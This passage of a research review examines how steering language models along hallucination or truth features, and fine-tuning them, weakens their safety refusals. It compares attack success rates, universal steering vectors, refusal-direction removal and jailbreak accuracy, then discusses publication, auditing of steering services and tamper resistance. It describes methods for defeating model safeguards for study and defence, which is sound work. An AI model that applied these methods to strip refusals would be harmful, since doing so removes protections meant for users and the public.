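| Partly harmful, with projection | 73.6% | 4.0% | 1.9% |

With harmless data, the model gave few unsafe replies to AdvBench even without the projection, which reduced them from about 15 to about 3. The benefit was much clearer with harmful data, where the projection preserved nearly all refusals and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar.

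As a control, the researchers protected randomly chosen SAE features instead of the refusal features. Attack success on AdvBench after the partly harmful training was then 40.0%, compared with 4.0% when they protected the refusal features. The choice of features therefore matters a lot. The steering experiment had no random control, so it can't show the same about its direction.

The paper overstates its method's gain in accuracy. It reports an improvement of about 19 points over ordinary fine-tuning without LoRA, from 56.15% to 75.09%. But the seven scores it lists for ordinary fine-tuning average 68.7%, so the improvement is about 6 points. The method scored 1.3 points lower than LoRA.

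A larger limitation is that these experiments do not test the trade-off they are meant to solve, because they measure common-sense accuracy and refusals after fine-tuning but not whether the model hallucinates less. The researchers also did not try using the projection to remove the refusal component from their own steering vector and then repeating the test on Llama-3. If attack success had stayed low while TruthfulQA accuracy still rose, the result would have strongly supported their explanation and provided a useful fix. Removing the component might not have been enough, however, because Korznikov and colleagues found that vectors with almost no refusal component can still defeat refusals.

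### Correcting truth and safety separately

Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *ARREST*, share the view that hallucination and unsafe output have a common cause, which they call representational misalignment. In practice, they train one correction for each. A small network G, with about 33 million parameters, reads the activations h at one layer of a frozen model and replaces them with corrected ones. For truthfulness, the target ĥ is the activation that the same model produces when the prompt already includes the right answer. For safety, the target comes from the chat version of the model, which has had safety training. The network learns to minimise

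L = log(1 − D(G(h))) + λ · ‖G(h) − ĥ‖²

averaged over the training examples. D is a second network that estimates how likely an activation is to be a genuine target, so the first term falls as G gets better at fooling it. The second term keeps each correction close to its own target.

The truthfulness network raised LLaMA-2-7B's share of correct answers on TruthfulQA from 13.8% to 47.0%, compared with 44.3% for inference-time intervention. Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 21.0% to 26.9% on that benchmark, and asking it to reflect on its own answers worked slightly better. On TriviaQA, it improved from 10.1% to 49.2% with the network.

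The better of two safety networks lowered LLaMA-2-7B's attack success rate on AdvBench from 84.0% to 46.0%. The rate for the model's ordinary chat version was 0.2%. Across four models and four sets of requests, chat versions did better than this network in 15 of 16 comparisons. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that their measure of attack success counts only stock phrases as refusals, so a reply that explains why threatening somebody is a crime, without apologising or declining, is counted as a successful attack.

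Their figures support the objection. As a second measure, a language model checked the same network's AdvBench replies for indirect refusals and found them in 80.4%. That figure and the 46% attack success rate add up to 126%, so at least 26% of the replies must have counted both as successful attacks and as indirect refusals. The real attack success rate is probably well below 46%, though still likely above the chat model's.

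The most informative result on the trade-off comes from a baseline in which Dasgupta and colleagues adapted inference-time intervention to steer towards safety instead of truth. Attack success fell in 15 of 16 comparisons and did not change in the other, so steering does not have to weaken refusals. But these were base models steered towards safety, so the result does not show that a chat model's refusals would survive steering towards truth.

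The main results also test each network only on its own task, so they do not show how the truthfulness network affects refusals or whether the two networks work together. A developer who wanted both would have to run them at the same time and repeat all the measurements.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Measuring refusals after every change takes time, especially for someone choosing among thousands of SAE features. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether one could predict which features would cause side effects before steering them. He measured two kinds, instability and collateral, for 300 features in each of four models. An effect is unstable if the same steering changes the model's next-word predictions in different ways in different texts. It has high collateral if it also changes many other features in a later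 layer.

The reason to expect some success is that a small push has a roughly linear effect. If u is the activity of another feature and g is its gradient with respect to the activations, adding αd changes it by about

Δu ≈ α (g · d)

Steering a feature whose direction resembles those of many others should therefore disturb many of them. Duan trained a simple model to predict these side effects from statistics that need no steering, such as how crowded a feature's direction is by its neighbours, how often other features are active at the same time, and how strongly the direction affects the output vocabulary.

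In Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted and measured rankings for the number of disturbed features had a correlation of 0.63. On new texts, the features predicted to be best disturbed about a quarter fewer other features, relative to the size of their effect, than those predicted to be worst, but they were not significantly more stable. The method improved both measures in GPT-2-small, only stability in Pythia-70M, and only the disturbance of other features, by a small amount, in Gemma-2-2B. The statistic that predicted best also differed between models, so a developer would have to refit the predictor for each one.

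Duan did not measure lost refusals as a side effect. The method might extend to predicting them, but this would probably be harder for two reasons. First, the linear approximation holds for small pushes, while Llama-3 stopped refusing only under larger ones. Second, Korznikov and colleagues found that a feature that makes a model comply with a harmful request in one category usually fails on requests from other categories, so a screen based on a few requests would miss many of the dangerous features.

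## What an adversary gains and who has the access

An attacker has to change a model's activations or weights to amplify a hallucination feature. Most chatbot users can't do this, because they can only send text. Some companies let customers steer the features of a hosted model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it freely and pass the altered copy to people who take it for the original. How useful a hallucination feature is to an attacker depends on which kind of access they have and what else that access lets them do.

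### Text access alone

Someone who can only type prompts can't use a steering vector or a list of neurons directly, but might be able to use one indirectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review by experts from many countries, warns that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. An attacker could look for inputs that strongly activate a hallucination feature in an open model, then try to mislead the closed one with the same inputs. There is little evidence that this would work. Obeso and colleagues' probes let one model detect names that another had invented, but an input that makes one model invent names may not have that effect on another.

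These attackers also have simpler options. A person who wants a false article can often get one by asking, and the persona vector for hallucination came from answers that a model made up on request. A person who wants harmful compliance can use jailbreaks that need only text. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 of them on Anthropic's Claude models, and the strongest got past the company's safety classifiers 92% to 100% of the time.

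### Services that let customers steer

Korznikov and colleagues tested Goodfire's public service for steering Llama-3.1-8B with SAE features. They chose a feature labelled "brand identity", which a business might use to control its writing style. At the service's default settings, steering with this feature made the model comply with two harmful requests. In one case the model refused to write a scam email and then wrote it anyway, and in the other it presented harmful instructions as fiction. Two requests are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a customer could weaken the model's refusals without meaning to.

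A deliberate attacker can do much better than random steering. The researchers combined random vectors into one and tested it on requests not used to build it. On average, models complied about four times as often as under random steering. Llama-3.1-70B complied with 50.4% of the requests, about double its rate under random steering, and Falcon3-7B went from 5.7% to 63.4%, though the method did poorly on Qwen2.5-32B. The attacker needed only to be able to steer the model and read its replies, not to know what any direction represented, so a published hallucination feature would have helped little.

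A customer who steers towards hallucination mostly gets false answers in their own session. To deceive others, they would have to build a product on the service, and they could then put misleading instructions in the product's prompt instead of steering. Customers may also be able to remove refusals without steering if the company offers fine-tuning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from both the open Llama-2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo.

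### Steering compared with fine-tuning

With downloaded weights, an attacker can use any method in the literature, so a hallucination feature has to compete with fine-tuning. The fairest comparison comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who tried both on Llama-3-8B with the same harmful requests and the same judge. The fine-tuning results here are for training without LoRA:

| Change to the model | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
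|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Steering towards hallucination, strength 1 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Steering towards truth, strength 5 | 74.8% | 66.5% |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| Fine-tuning on data with 10% harmful examples | 86.0% | 71.9% |

Fine-tuning on partly harmful data removed the most refusals and did not reduce the model's measured capability. Its average score on seven sets of mostly common-sense questions rose from 67.2% to 69.3%. Most of the training data covered that kind of question, so the score is weak evidence about the model's other abilities.

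Fine-tuning looks nearly 19 times as effective as random steering, for which Korznikov and colleagues reported a figure of 4.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. The two results are not strictly comparable, partly because the studies used different versions of Llama, requests and judges.

A larger problem is that 4.6% is an average over 1,000 unselected vectors, whereas 86.0% is the result for one model that the researchers had trained on harmful answers. An attacker can try many vectors and keep whichever works. The average also combines very different rates, since random steering succeeded on 13% of attempts at requests involving fraud but only 0.1% of those involving economic harm. If attempts were independent, an attacker trying 50 random vectors would have a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.87⁵⁰) of at least one success at the 13% rate, and about a 5% chance at the 0.1% rate. Fine-tuning is still more convenient,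 because the attacker gets a model that usually complies and does not have to sort through failed attempts.

Neither figure measures the effect of a hallucination feature. The closest evidence is still that amplifying H-Neurons changed compliance by a few percentage points on requests that already contained jailbreak text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open models, and that the concern is highly motivated actors. Such actors would have little reason to choose this method.

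### Passing on an altered model

A distributor has a different aim, because the victims are the model's later users. They write their own prompts, so the distributor cannot ask the model for false answers and has to change the model itself. Steering can be part of that change, because the distributor can build a constant shift in activations, like the one Li and colleagues used, into the model's parameters.

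An adversary could also fine-tune the model instead of manipulating its hallucination features. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, training models on made-up answers made them hallucinate almost all the time. Fine-tuning can also implant particular false facts, which manipulating a general hallucination feature cannot do. A propagandist who wants a model to repeat one claim would therefore fine-tune the model.

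The feature might help a saboteur avoid detection. Training a model on made-up answers can also weaken its refusals, as in Tang and colleagues' study, and a basic safety test would catch that. Slightly increasing the activity of a few dozen neurons might make the model less reliable without such an obvious sign. But nobody has shown that users would miss the change, and the re-tests of the H-Neurons suggest that it might barely affect factual accuracy. Of the four kinds of access, this is where a hallucination feature could plausibly add the most, but the case for it rests more on reasoning than on experiments.

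### Whether jailbroken answers are accurate

An attacker who wants working instructions needs an answer that is correct as well as compliant, but early measures of jailbreaks did not check correctness. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, argued that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations. They compared automatic checks with expert reviews of 200 replies. A check for stock refusal phrases counted 95 replies as successful attacks, of which the experts rejected 55. A more careful classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark, counted 110, of which the experts rejected 40.

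Mei and colleagues then built stricter checks, which test code by running it and compare technical answers with reference material from experts. For one attack on Llama-2-7B, the success rate was 51% by the phrase check, 28% by HarmBench's classifier and 9% by the new checks. But their definition of hallucination includes replies that argue against the request, wander off topic or make no sense, so these figures do not show how many replies were fluent but false. The new checks also missed 22 of the 90 replies that the experts considered harmful.

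Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure accuracy directly. They made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, for which the right answers are known, and then used jailbreaks to get answers anyway. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

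The second figure includes only questions the model answered, so refusals do not affect it. One attack on Llama-3.1-70B had a tax of 91% on school mathematics. The model normally got 94% of these questions right, but only about 8% after the jailbreak. Other methods had a far lower tax, and fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy. The tax was about as high in the largest Llama as in the smaller ones.

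Newer evidence contradicts the finding about size, at least for Claude. Zhu and colleagues found that Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when there was no limit on how long it could think. The studies may differ partly because most of the attacks on Claude encoded the request, and the weaker models often failed to decode it, whereas few of the earlier attacks required such a skill. The average loss was smaller on questions that mainly test recall (12.0% on one biology test) than on questions that require reasoning (21.8% on a set of hard science questions). Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks degrading a model's answers when arguing that the model is safe to release.

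Multiple-choice questions are only a rough substitute for dangerous instructions, but the trend is clear enough. In 2024, defenders could hope that a jailbreak would often degrade the model's answer. They now have much less reason to hope for this with the strongest models or with fine-tuning.

### Who benefits from more fabrication

Amplifying a hallucination feature would bring back the loss of accuracy that better jailbreaks avoid. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and fails if any step is wrong. If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole procedure is correct with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 80% per step, this falls to about 11%. An attacker who accepted slightly more fabrication for slightly more compliance would usually be worse off, and might not know which steps were wrong.

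Such an attacker would have more use for the same research as a way to detect or reduce hallucinations. A monitor like that of Obeso and colleagues might help the attacker identify which parts of a jailbroken answer to distrust. Steering towards truth weakened Llama-3's refusals, and it might also make the harmful answers more accurate. However, Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure that accuracy, and the invented crime statistics in one of their examples give some reason to doubt that it improved.

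More fabrication suits an attacker spreading falsehoods better than one seeking a weapon, because errors in the output don't hinder the spread of falsehoods as long as they look believable.

### Whether to publish

The case for publishing is that a new method adds little when easier ones already exist. Arditi and colleagues argue this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which shows how to remove refusals from 13 open chat models. They estimate that jailbreaking a 70-billion-parameter model with their method costs less than $5 in computing. They concede that this "marginally lowers the bar", but they do not think it substantially changes the risk of releasing open weights, because people already knew how to remove safeguards by fine-tuning. The method preserved most of the models' abilities, although their TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

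The case against publishing is that it could reduce the cost and skill needed to remove a model's safeguards. If many people leave safeguards alone because removing them is difficult, a cheap method with public code could lead more people to try. Each paper might make removal only slightly easier and still contribute to a large change over several years. The $5 figure can support either side because it shows both how little protection open models had in 2024 and how much easier the research had made it to remove that protection.

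Mei and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their data to develop better jailbreaks, and say that they released the evaluation method but not specific attacks. Korznikov and colleagues say in their impact statement that they disclosed their findings to encourage stronger safeguards and to warn against treating steering as inherently safe. They do not weigh this benefit there against what an attacker might learn from the universal vector they describe in the paper.

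The argument that disclosure adds little assumes that fine-tuning will remain an easy alternative, but developers are trying to make it harder. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that attackers could restore dangerous knowledge that leading methods had made a model forget, either by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples or by editing particular directions in its activations. If developers blocked only fine-tuning, published directions would become more useful to attackers. Research could easily leave that gap, because *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that tests of tamper resistance have focused mainly on fine-tuning, although a full assessment should also cover steering and model editing.

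The case for publishing hallucination features is currently clearer than the case for publishing refusal directions. An attacker can use a refusal direction to make a model comply without much loss of accuracy. Hallucination features give weaker and less certain control over compliance, and using them tends to make the answers worse. Publication also lets other researchers re-test the claims, which is how the doubts about the H-Neurons emerged.

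### Limiting access and auditing steering services

A company that runs a closed model can let customers read a feature without letting them change it. It could show a score for how likely each name or date is to be invented, which would provide much of the honesty benefit without giving attackers access to the activations. An attacker could still use these scores to check jailbroken answers, but the company could withhold the scores for requests it blocks or finds suspicious.

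A company that offers steering can restrict customers to a fixed list of features and limit the steering strength. Refusing arbitrary vectors would stop the universal attack in the form that Korznikov and colleagues tested, but would not solve the problem with "brand identity". Removing every feature that can break a refusal is hardly possible, since most of the features they tested broke at least one, and the labels didn't help predict which would. Testing 1,000 features on 100 requests at eight strengths would take 800,000 replies for a single layer, and would still miss combinations of features, including 499,500 possible pairs.

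A more practical audit would sample features and random directions at the highest strength the service allows, and measure false answers as well as refusals. The service could also filter replies, whichever feature a customer uses. A filter can catch harmful instructions, but it will be less reliable at catching invented facts, because that requires accurate information about the subject.

### Checking models and tools for tampering

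People who download a model can check its files against the publisher's by comparing cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one number in that file. Comparing hashes would therefore reveal a change to a few dozen neurons that no ordinary test of behaviour would detect. Developers should check sparse autoencoders in the same way, since Ahlers and colleagues showed that a tampered one can change what an unmodified model writes.

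A matching hash proves that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that the publisher is honest. It also helps little with the many legitimate variants of open models, because fine-tuning changes the file too. Users of these variants need to know who made the changes and how the new version performs on tests of accuracy and refusal. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists measures of this kind, including logs that certify how a model was trained, new safety tests after each modification, and product liability for companies that deploy modified models. Liability may deter a company with a reputation and assets, but not someone who uploads a model anonymously and disappears.

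None of these checks stops an attacker from altering their own copy of the model. Developers would need safeguards that survive tampering, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, describes these as promising but at an early stage. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the best methods for removing knowledge after training withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Leaving biohazard-related text out of the pretraining data made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later.

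*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the evidence for filtering. It argues that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues reported for filtered models comes from how the models' parameters represent the calculation, and that one can easily reproduce it in an unfiltered model. To see how this could happen, suppose a model uses a weight w but stores it as u, with w = u/10. The gradient for u is one-tenth as large as it would be for w, and each change to u moves w by only one-tenth as much. An ordinary training step therefore moves w one-hundredth of the usual distance, although the model computes exactly the same thing. An attacker who noticed this could compensate by taking larger steps.

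Even if filtering works, it protects only against accurate dangerous answers, not false ones. A model that never learned about a pathogen may invent an answer when someone bypasses its refusals, and amplifying a hallucination feature could make that more likely. Encryption that requires authorised keys to run or change a model would protect against both kinds of misuse, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that nobody has yet demonstrated it at the scale of the most advanced models.
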